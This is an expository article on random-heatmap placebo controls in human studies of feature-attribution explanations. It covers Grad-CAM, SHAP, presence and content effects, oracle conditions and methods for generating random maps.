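# Random-heatmap controls in human studies of feature-attribution explanations

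## Heatmap explanations and how their usefulness is tested with people

To explain a machine-learning model's prediction, a feature-attribution method gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a variable) a score for how much it contributed. Developers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with colour or highlighting laid over the input, stronger where the score is higher. Papers about images often call this a saliency map. Heatmaps are meant to help people understand the model better or make better decisions with its help, and researchers test whether they do in experiments with human participants. In some of these experiments, one group sees a random heatmap, whose highlights look like an explanation but were chosen by the experimenter without reference to the model's reasoning. Including this group lets researchers separate the effect of seeing any highlights from the effect of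 the information in them.

### How a prediction becomes a heatmap

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a linear classifier that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake. It gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review by which side of a threshold the sum falls on, so a word's weight can serve directly as its score. The heatmap shaded the ten most heavily weighted words in each review, with the heaviest in the darkest blue. In one practice review it highlighted "my" many times, and a participant concluded that the reviews with the most "my" and "I" were fake. Lai and Tan left out the sign of the weights because showing it would have given away the classifier's answer, so readers could see that "my" mattered but had to work out whether it suggested a genuine or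 a fake review.

A neural network that classifies photographs has no single weight for each pixel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM for such networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose "feature maps" are coarse grids recording where in the picture the network has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score for a chosen class responds to it, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the resulting heatmap is a soft blob over the cat if the chosen class is "cat" and over the dog if it is "dog".

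SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, works on any kind of input and is common for tables of variables. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction that it brings, and averages that credit over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features the calculation collapses to a short formula,

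$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]),$$

the weight times the distance of the feature's value from its mean. A heavily weighted variable with an exactly average value gets a SHAP score of zero, though its raw weight would put it at the top of the list. So there is no one "real" heatmap for a prediction, and a study of real heatmaps is always a study of some particular method.

### The usual experiment

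In the standard user study, people do a task with or without the explanation, and the experimenter compares the results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the "behavioral value" of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% showed each person only one condition. About 30% put every participant through all the conditions, and the rest mixed the two designs.

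*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) is a typical example. It asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Alongside each photograph, participants saw twelve similar pictures and the network's labels for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on those twelve pictures, which might help by showing the features the network relied on. In a photograph correctly labelled "train", for instance, the heatmap highlighted the rails, and in another wrongly labelled "train", it highlighted something that looked like rails. Someone who noticed this could guess how the network would label the next picture with rails in it. Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without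 (p = 0.045).

That gain is small, and many studies do not find one. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps on images, 47 of which had a comparison without explanations. Of those 47, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a harm and 70.2% a null effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report different effects on different measures or in different conditions.

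### What the experimenters measure

"Helping" can mean several things, and five outcomes recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which a person gives the correct answer.
- Agreement is the percentage of cases in which a person gives the machine's answer. Some papers, Lai and Tan's among them, call this trust.
- Discrimination is agreement when the machine is right minus agreement when it is wrong.
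- Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- Confidence is how sure people say they are of their own answers.

Accuracy is by far the most common. In Müller's review 77.9% of the studies measured it, and only 13.2% measured agreement. This matters because accuracy can rise for two quite different reasons. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the machine is right in a share *p* of cases. Then

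$$\text{accuracy} = p \times A_{\text{right}} + (1-p) \times (1 - A_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the two *A*s are agreement when the machine is right and when it is wrong. If *p* is 75% and people simply agree ten points more often across the board, they gain 7.5 points on the cases the machine gets right and lose 2.5 on the others. Accuracy goes up by five points, and nobody has become any better at spotting a mistake. What most designers want is closer to what Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe as appropriate reliance, which means agreeing with the machine when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Discrimination puts a number on that.

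*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with real data. In this experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also got short explanations of the advice, written in prose rather than shown as heatmaps. Explanations raised accuracy by about three points. Agreement with correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Discrimination, the difference between the rates of agreement with correct and wrong advice, went from 9.9 to 12.3 points, which Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish from no change. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures might well conclude that the explanations had helped people catch errors.

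Simulatability tests need different precautions because participants predict the model's behaviour rather than the truth. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the forward-test examples, because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. They also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that knowing the true answer would not help participants predict the output. More recent work often replaces the human participant with a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this shift and warns that such simulators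 can make predictions without using the explanation.

Self-reports are easy to collect but a poor substitute for any of these. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. In the cat-and-horse study, heatmaps raised the share of people's predictions that were correct but did not change their confidence.

### What a two-group comparison leaves open

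The natural explanation for the 5.6-point difference between the two groups in that study is that people learned something from the heatmaps about what the network responds to. Other explanations are possible because the groups differed in more than the information they received.

The group shown heatmaps had a richer, more colourful display, which may simply keep people engaged with a dull task. The group may also have believed that the machine had reasons for its answers. A highlighted answer looks justified, and people may trust it more for that reason without checking the justification.

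Heatmaps also change where people look. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were of the kind a heatmap can highlight, such as an animal's legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps, when people more often mentioned things like the background or colours. Closer attention to the animal might improve predictions even if the highlights were wrong. However, in a study of AI advice for hospital rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' gaze to the explanation area without significantly changing how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

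Müller also cites several studies in which heatmaps slowed people down. Spending longer on each case may by itself improve people's performance, or it may tire them and make them do worse. Only 14.7% of the studies in the review measured solution times, so readers can't check for these effects in most of them.

Any of these differences could account for some, or conceivably all, of a 5.6-point gap. Recruiting more people would not separate their effects, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

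### The random heatmap as a placebo

The remedy is to add a third group that sees random heatmaps. If the colours, number of highlights and instructions are the same, this group sees an equally rich display and has the same grounds for thinking that the machine has reasons. Its participants probably also spend about as long on the task. Their attention is only roughly matched, because random highlights draw the eye to different places than real ones do. The third group doesn't get the information about the model, so a difference between the results for real and random heatmaps points to an effect of the highlights' content, while a difference between random heatmaps and no explanation points to an effect of their mere presence. Lai and Tan included such a group in their hotel-review study, found that random highlights also raised agreement, and referred to "the placebo effect".

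Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, explain that medical researchers count a treatment as effective only if it does more than a sham treatment such as a sugar pill, because the sham alone can make patients feel better. They add that this kind of control is not the norm in studies of new interfaces. In studies of explanations, the equivalent is a placebo explanation, which is anything presented as an explanation that carries no information about the prediction, such as a random heatmap. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes placebo explanations as relatively underused in explainable AI. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used the term for the control in a large experiment, which found that real attributions were of marginal use.

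*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included a placebo group in a test of written explanations. The placebo was an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and statistical tests found no difference among the three. Real explanations raised average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95. The placebo raised it to 3.90, an increase just short of statistical significance, and the analysis found no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Without the placebo group, the increase in confidence could have been credited to the content of the real explanations.

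The placebo analogy is imperfect because a random heatmap can mislead participants. A sugar pill has no active ingredient, so it affects a patient only through expectation, but a random heatmap always highlights something. If it happens to highlight the sky above a train, a participant who takes it seriously may conclude that the network recognises trains by the sky, and will then predict worse than someone who saw no heatmap. Colin and colleagues (2021) found this kind of harm in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They included an uninformative map as a control in case explanations merely made participants more engaged, and participants who saw it predicted the model less well than those given no explanation. Their map marked whatever stands out visually in a picture, regardless of the model, so it was not strictly random. When real heatmaps beat random ones, some of the gap may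 therefore be harm done by the random ones, and researchers need a group with no explanation to measure how much.

### A different test with a similar name

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also used randomisation, but to test whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned rather than whether they help people. They computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, computed the heatmap again and measured how similar the two were. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot be showing anything the network has learned. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task,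 and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

This test scrambles the model, runs the attribution method on it as usual, and scores the similarity between two images, without having anyone do a task. A random-heatmap control keeps the model intact, shows people arbitrary highlights, and measures what they do. Passing the first test is weak evidence of how a method will do in the second. Grad-CAM passed the first test in 2018, and it was also by far the most common method in Müller's review, where most comparisons with a no-explanation group reported at least one null effect.

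## Choosing the comparison conditions

An experiment can only measure differences between the conditions it includes, and each extra condition requires more participants. Researchers who test heatmaps therefore have to decide in advance which other explanations for their result to rule out.

### What each comparison isolates

In the simplest condition, people do the task alone. If a second group also sees the model's prediction, the difference between the two groups measures the value of the advice. If a third group sees the prediction with a real heatmap, the difference between the second and third groups measures the value of adding the heatmap. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used this kind of sequence for parole decisions. Its 48 participants each made decisions unaided, with an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with a recommendation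 plus an explanation of its fairness. The order of the conditions varied so that practice would not favour any of them.

Without the prediction-only condition, researchers can mistake the benefit of seeing the prediction for a benefit of the heatmap. Müller cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) in which people who received advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who received advice without explanations.

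The no-explanation condition also has to include everything in the explained condition except the explanation. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness*, language models standing in for human readers judged how large the error in an electricity forecast was. Their average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs, and 3.92 when they also saw SHAP scores, figures on the forecasting model's accuracy and a written explanation of both. Comparing only these two conditions would overstate the effect of the written explanation, because judges who saw the scores and figures without it already averaged 3.81. The remaining difference of 0.11 was not statistically significant.

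Studies with human participants can have the same problem. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people practised making decisions about filing for social security. After each practice case, an AI agent gave one group real explanations and another group placebo explanations, while the no-explanation group got no help from the agent. A difference between the placebo and no-explanation groups could therefore come from having an agent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared the same three kinds of condition and did not find placebo explanations significantly more satisfying than none. The paper suggests that giving all groups a more similar experience might have shown the expected difference.

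Random highlights make the control group's experience much more like that of people who see real heatmaps. But even if people do better with real heatmaps, the comparison doesn't show what kind of information helped them. The heatmaps may have helped only by marking sensible places to look, which a map made without the model could also do. Researchers can test this by comparing real heatmaps with two kinds of substitute. Bottom-up saliency maps, which Colin and colleagues used as a control, mark visually striking areas. Human attention maps mark the areas that people look at or consider important. If real heatmaps do no better than these substitutes, the benefit doesn't depend on learning anything about the model.

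Whether a substitute is a fair comparison depends on the task. One of the networks in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. A human attention map would presumably mark the animal, which would help someone name the species but mislead someone trying to predict this network's answer.

Finally, researchers can include an oracle, a heatmap drawn to give away the answer. Comparing it with a no-explanation condition tests whether any heatmap could help participants in the experiment.

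### Splitting the benefit into presence and content

Let *Y* be the average outcome in a condition, such as the percentage of correct answers. The total benefit of real heatmaps is then the sum of two differences:

$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total benefit}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{none}})}_{\text{presence effect}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{random}})}_{\text{content effect}}$$

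Suppose people get 60% of cases right with no explanation, 64% with random highlights and 66% with real heatmaps. The presence effect (random highlights versus no explanation) is four points, and the content effect (real heatmaps versus random highlights) is two. A study without the random group would report a six-point benefit, even though meaningless highlights could have produced four of those points.

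*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzes Lai and Tan's hotel-review data. Adding real heatmaps to the classifier's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and adding random ones raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The presence effect is therefore 7 points and the content effect 3, although the content effect is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Random heatmaps also made people agree more often with the classifier, which was usually right, so the 7-point gain doesn't mean that the random highlights taught anyone to spot fake reviews.

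The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because the random condition cancels out. Reading its two parts as the effects of presence and content takes an assumption, which is that random highlights do no harm of their own. To see what happens when they do, let *g* be the gain from seeing any highlights, *c* the gain from the information in the real ones, and *h* the harm that random ones do by misleading people. Then

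$$Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{none}} = g - h, \qquad Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{random}} = c + h.$$

The harm makes the measured presence effect too small and the measured content effect too large by the same amount, so their total is still *g* + *c*. In the example above, suppose that random highlights also mislead people, which lowers the random group's score by five points to 59%. The measured presence effect falls to −1 and the measured content effect rises to 7, although the information in the real heatmaps still adds only two points.

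In a worse case, people score 60% with no explanation, 60% with real heatmaps and 55% with random ones. A study that compared only real and random heatmaps would report the five-point difference as a success, even though people did no better with real heatmaps than with no explanation. If random heatmaps can lower scores, the measured content effect is best read as an upper limit on the value of the information.

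The split also assumes that *g* is the same for real and random heatmaps. A highlight on a cat's face may look more convincing than one on the carpet behind it. Any extra trust that results will count as part of the content effect, even if people learn nothing from the highlight.

Müller's review contains mixed evidence on whether bad highlights harm performance. Chu and colleagues (2020), Leemann and colleagues (2023) and Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) all varied the quality of heatmaps and found little effect on performance. In one of these studies, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Maehigashi and colleagues also found a drawback to good maps, which led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. But in Ray and colleagues' work (2019), poorly rated maps lowered performance. The clearest harm came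 from an experiment on visual quality control by Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeldt (2024), in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanations, and misplaced highlights did more damage than any other type of AI error.

Müller's explanation is that the quality of a map matters only if the task depends on knowing where something is. An inspector looking for a fault can miss it because the highlight is somewhere else. Someone guessing a person's age already knows where to look, and the hard part is judging the age from the wrinkles. If this is right, random highlights are most likely to be harmless in tasks where real heatmaps help least, and researchers should expect some harm from them in tasks that heatmaps suit well.

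### Positive controls

When real heatmaps make no difference, the heatmaps may be unhelpful, or the experiment may have been unable to detect their effect. Drug researchers have the same problem. *International Conference on Harmonisation; Choice of Control Group in Clinical Trials* (1999), a notice from the US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments when there is one. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a condition that should work. If it works and the new treatment doesn't, the treatment is probably ineffective, but if neither works, researchers can learn little about the treatment from the trial.

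Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included an oracle map as an approximate upper limit on how much heatmaps could help. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and randomly assigned the rest to seven groups of five to seven. One group saw no heatmaps. Each of the other six saw maps from one source, which was Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (another attribution method for images) or the oracle, either on the 32 training examples only or on the test questions as well.

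Every participant did two tasks. In model selection, they compared two networks for detecting trains and buses. Im and colleagues had trained one on correct labels and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains or buses. Participants said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 pictures, and which they would deploy in three scenarios. In counterfactual simulation, which had 12 questions, they saw a network's prediction for a picture and said whether blurring a large patch of the picture would change the prediction.

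In the oracle for model selection, when a network detected a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the picture contained none. When the network detected nothing, its map highlighted some other object. If the two networks agreed, both maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident network. Participants also saw the difference between the two maps, which always indicated the correct answer. The oracle for counterfactual simulation revealed less about the correct answer. It highlighted a vehicle after a positive prediction and scattered its highlights after a negative one, to suggest that blurring could change only positive predictions.

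| Heatmaps | Model selection: accuracy | p | Counterfactual simulation: accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – | 56.9% | – |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 0.074 | 65.3% | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 0.906 | 63.1% | 0.438 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 0.518 | 54.2% | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 0.010 | 63.3% | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 0.875 | 58.3% | 0.867 |
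| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 0.249 | 68.1% | 0.171 |

Each p-value compares a group with the one that saw no heatmaps. Im and colleagues made six such comparisons per task, so they lowered the significance threshold to 0.0083, and no comparison met it. Participants in the oracle group got only 75.6% of the model-selection questions right, even though they could see the answer throughout.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was very small. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 9 to 12 points on either side of each average. These widths match what one would get by treating every answer as independent, but each person gave 12 or 15 answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even if the answers were independent, a group would have needed to score about 84% in model selection to differ significantly from 67.8%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

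The study would probably have detected the effect if people had made full use of the oracle. Anyone who read it correctly would have got all 12 picture questions right, and a group that did so would have scored about 94% overall if it matched the no-heatmap group on the other three. Participants' descriptions suggest that they read the maps in very different ways. One person in an oracle group thought that a network looked for "long horizontal smears". People did learn something from the oracle, since 5 of the 12 who saw it mentioned false alarms on cars and other vehicles, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no heatmaps. In the blurring task, however, heatmaps may have distracted people from noticing that blurring left negative predictions unchanged. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, compared with 4 of 12 with the oracle and 3 of 24 with real heatmaps.

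This makes the null results for the real heatmaps hard to interpret. The Grad-CAM group, which saw maps throughout, scored 66.7%, about the same as the group without maps. Grad-CAM's maps may contain nothing useful for choosing between these networks. However, the oracle map, which contained the complete answer, produced no detectable gain either, so the cause could equally be too few participants, too few training examples or the difficulty of reading any heatmap for this purpose. If the oracle group had scored 95%, Grad-CAM's 66.7% would have been evidence against its maps.

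The study had no random-heatmap group, so its most striking result remains unexplained. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 19 points lower in model selection than those who saw no heatmaps, a difference that just missed the corrected significance threshold. A group shown random but equally cluttered maps could have shown whether SmoothGrad's content misled participants or the clutter alone lowered their scores.

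Researchers who want to use an oracle should pilot it on a few people and revise it until those people can read it. The oracle also has to appear at the same stage as the real heatmaps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, for example, participants saw heatmaps only during training. An oracle for that design would have to teach the model's general rule, because the answers to particular training examples would not help participants later.

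Researchers can do part of the oracle's job by calculation, before they recruit anyone for the heatmap groups. *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines the "theoretic value of explanation" as

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing,$$

where *R<sub>X</sub>* is the expected performance of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the case, and *R<sub>∅</sub>* is that of one who knows only how common each answer is. If the difference is small, no explanation can achieve much. If it is large, the next step is to ask how much of it people already capture without an explanation. For the hotel reviews, they captured only about a fifth, which left plenty of room for improvement.

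The same paper analyses a task in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. With one exception, the highlights offered almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a two-point loss to a one-point gain, about what one would expect from the calculation. However, researchers still need an oracle group to test whether people can extract the available information from a heatmap, because the calculation can't show this.

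### How the verdict changes with the baseline

Random and substitute maps are rare in this literature. Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications. Among these, Müller names three that compared real heatmaps with randomly selected image areas, three that used bottom-up saliency and two that used human attention maps. Experiments with text, such as Lai and Tan's, were outside the review's scope.

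Müller describes chance as perhaps the weakest baseline, yet real heatmaps did not always beat it. Lu and colleagues (2021) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) found an advantage over random areas, but their participants saw only fragments of a picture. A random fragment may not show the relevant object, so it is easier to beat than random highlights on a complete picture. Chu and colleagues found no advantage in the age-guessing study. Four more publications compared people's performance to random guessing, and none found that heatmaps beat guessing in every condition.

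Real heatmaps did better than bottom-up saliency maps when people predicted the model's output, but not when they classified images. Human attention maps are a harder test, because researchers often treat them as the true record of what matters in an image. Schuessler and Weiß (2019) found that people recognised fragments chosen by an attribution method as accurately as fragments chosen by humans. Other work in the review found that this depends on the method and the type of image.

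Heatmaps fared worst against more elaborate explanations, such as heatmaps combined with similar example images. In the 25 studies that made such comparisons, plain heatmaps did worse in 76.0% and better in 16.6%. Müller cautions that researchers often design these studies to show off a new method.

People with heatmaps also usually did no better than the AI working alone. In the few studies where they did better, some control groups without heatmaps, or with deliberately uninformative ones, improved by similar amounts. One would expect this if much of the gain had little to do with the heatmaps' content.

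This ranking of baselines is only a rough guide. The studies behind each comparison used different tasks, and only 52.9% of all the studies in the review reported a statistical analysis of performance. Results against the same baseline can also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, real explanations led to significantly higher puzzle scores than placebo ones, but people were about equally satisfied with both.

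### The smallest set of conditions for each question

Few research questions need every condition. The table lists the minimum set of conditions for the most common questions. "No explanation" means that participants see no highlights, but they still see the prediction if the other groups do.

| Research question | Conditions needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model's advice help people? | Person alone, no explanation |
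| Do heatmaps add anything to the advice? | No explanation, real heatmaps |
| Do highlights affect people even when they carry no information? | No explanation, random highlights |
| Does the benefit come from what the heatmaps show? | No explanation, random highlights, real heatmaps |
| Does it matter that the highlights come from the model? | No explanation, bottom-up or human attention maps, real heatmaps |
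| If heatmaps don't help, is the experiment to blame? | No explanation, real heatmaps, oracle |
| Do people with heatmaps outperform the machine because of the heatmaps? | No explanation, real heatmaps, plus the model's own accuracy on the same cases |

The model's own accuracy is easy to include as a comparison because measuring it requires no participants. A study comparing two attribution methods should also have a no-explanation group, because one method can outperform the other even when both lower participants' performance.

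For a researcher who can run four groups and doesn't know whether the heatmaps will help, the best choice is usually no explanation, random highlights, real heatmaps and an oracle. The random group helps to interpret any benefit, and the oracle group a null result.

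## Generating the random highlights

A random heatmap should carry no information about the model's reasoning but otherwise look just like a real one. Meeting both requirements is hard because every way of making random maps also changes something else, such as the amount of colour on the screen or how often the highlights fall on the main object. If people react to one of these other changes, the experimenter will mistake their reaction for an effect of the heatmap's content.

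### People respond to how highlights look

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, gave every word in 150 sentences from online reviews a random score and displayed the scores as shades of red. They asked 50 crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shade was the only real information about importance, so the ratings should have depended on nothing else.

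Shade had by far the largest effect on importance ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, words in long sentences got lower ones, and ratings rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences. People also compared shades with each other, so a word seemed less important when its neighbours were darker. One participant, for example, rated a word 3 because it had the third-darkest shade.

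Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again when they repeated the study in German and when they replaced the random scores with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each part of the input as the input changes from blank to complete. The effect disappeared when they drew the scores as bars of equal width instead of colouring the words.

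*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the arrangement of highlights also affects how important each word seems. With random scores, a dark "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase made it seem less important. SHAP scores produced both effects too, though within phrases the influence came from the word on the right. Scattering highlights independently over a text therefore changes how people read each one, even if the number of highlights and their shades are correct.

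In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people how well Grad-CAM maps captured an object in a photograph. Each trial showed nine versions of one map at different display settings, and participants picked the versions that captured the object. On average, they approved 3.59 of the nine when the map spilled over the object's edges and 2.41 when it covered too little of the object. They tolerated spillover less when the highlights were scattered. As the fit improved, approvals rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contour lines as for plain masks, which show each area as on or off.

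The result suggests that oversized random maps will look more convincing than undersized ones, although Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps with a debatable fit, and their participants judged the maps rather than using them.

### Random words and random weights

The simplest method for text comes from Lai and Tan, who highlighted random words in each hotel review, matching the number of words highlighted in the real heatmap. If the experimenter also reuses the real heatmap's shades, the colour range stays the same too.

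Choosing words at random does not preserve the type of word highlighted. In ordinary English, random highlights often land on words like "the" and "of", which few readers would expect to matter. If the real highlights fall mostly on longer or more emotional words, people may prefer the real map for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers can address this by moving each real highlight to a random word of similar length and the same part of speech. Where real highlights tend to cover whole phrases, the random ones should too.

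When matching a random heatmap to a real one, the experimenter should count highlighted occurrences rather than distinct words. If the real heatmap highlights every "my" in a review, ten random words that each occur once will highlight much less of the text.

If the classifier has one weight per word, another option is to shuffle the weights once among words of similar length and frequency, then highlight the ten highest-weighted words in each review as usual. A word highlighted in one review will then tend to be highlighted in others, as in the real maps. However, participants may learn a consistent but false rule, which would make this control more harmful than scattered highlights.

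For explanations in the form of bar charts, the experimenter has to invent weights. Dinu and colleagues chose random features of Airbnb listings and drew their importance weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution splits a total of one into *n* positive weights, and "symmetric" means that it favours no feature over another. To make a draw, take an independent random number *g* for each feature from a gamma distribution with shape α and divide it by the sum:

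$$w_i = \frac{g_i}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}$$

The parameter α controls how even the split is. A large α gives nearly equal weights, a small α usually gives almost everything to one feature, and with α = 1 every possible split is equally likely. With five features and α = 1, each weight averages 20% and the largest averages 46%. If the longest bar in the real charts typically accounts for 70% of the total, α = 1 makes the random charts too flat, and the experimenter should lower α until the random charts match the real ones.

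Dirichlet weights are never negative, so if the real charts have bars in both directions, the random ones need random signs. The number of bars also matters, because a one-feature draw always gives a weight of exactly 1, and Dinu and colleagues showed between 1 and 19 features. They styled the charts identically in all conditions, which rules out differences in graphic design as an explanation of the results.

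### Noise and smooth blobs

For images, the crudest method is to shuffle the pixels of the real map. This preserves the exact amount of each colour but destroys every shape, so the result looks like television static. It looks so unlike the soft blobs of a Grad-CAM map that participants are unlikely to take it for an explanation. Participants who ignore it are in effect in the no-explanation condition, so the study will underestimate the presence effect and overestimate the content effect. Shuffling pixels is a reasonable control only for attribution methods whose real maps are grainy.

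Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made smoother maps for their age-guessing study. They picked an anchor point near the border of the image, sampled 50 points in a window around it, and placed a Gaussian (a round spot that fades towards its edges) on each point. They combined the spots, normalised the result in a similar way to the real maps, and used the same colour scale. They normalised the real maps by dividing each pixel's score by the image's 98th percentile, which keeps a few extreme pixels from making everything else look blank.

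The recipe matches the colour range of real maps but not their position, because it places the anchor point near the border to keep the highlights off the face. That suited Chu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people lose trust in a model when its explanation is visibly faulty. It is too harsh for a neutral control, because anyone can see that the map misses the face. For a neutral control, experimenters should draw the anchor points from the places where real maps tend to peak across the whole set of images.

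*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes random from misleading explanations, where each explanation is a set of example images. The study used a simulated learner to score how much each set would help someone predict the classifier. The random sets were spread evenly over the whole range of helpfulness, so some were quite useful. A heatmap that always avoids the important region is closer to the misleading sets than to the random ones.

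### Maps borrowed from other inputs

An experimenter can also shuffle the real maps among the photographs, so that each photograph appears with a map computed for another one. However many maps there are, an ordinary shuffle leaves an average of one in its original place, where participants would see it as a genuine explanation. The experimenter therefore needs a derangement, a shuffle that leaves nothing in place. An easy method is to reshuffle until no map matches its photograph, which takes about three attempts on average.

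A derangement breaks the link between each map and its input, while exactly preserving the area, shapes, colours and typical positions of the real maps across the whole set. This makes it the best default for most image studies. The written placebo in *Quality Without Usefulness* worked on the same principle.

Borrowing a heatmap from another item has two weaknesses. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a borrowed map often lands on the object anyway. Borrowed maps also fit texts badly, because the seventh token may be a noun in one review and a comma in another. For texts, the experimenter can borrow only the number, shades and spacing of the highlights from a text of similar length, and choose a random starting point among places where the word types roughly match.

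Shuffling maps across the whole set of inputs keeps them from revealing the network's prediction. Swapping maps only between inputs with different predictions ensures that a picture of a train never gets another train's map, but it can reveal the prediction if the network's maps look different for different predictions. For example, if maps are compact when the network detects a train and diffuse when it doesn't, every picture in which it detects a train will get a diffuse map, and participants could learn to infer the prediction from that.

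### Maps from scrambled and substitute models

The weight-scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues can also supply control maps. The experimenter scrambles a copy of the network, from the output layer downwards, and shows the copy's map next to the original network's prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two variants, shuffling the learned weights within a layer and training the copy on data with shuffled labels. The maps from all these procedures keep the attribution method's characteristic texture, which is hard to imitate with blobs.

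Unfortunately, heatmaps from randomised networks often still show the outline of the object. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), heatmaps from a method called LRP still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, and those from a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient still showed a handwritten 3. *GANMEX* (2020) reports the same problem for integrated gradients and two other methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes sensible-looking heatmaps of a handwritten zero from a network that was trained on random labels and whose predictions were no better than guesses.

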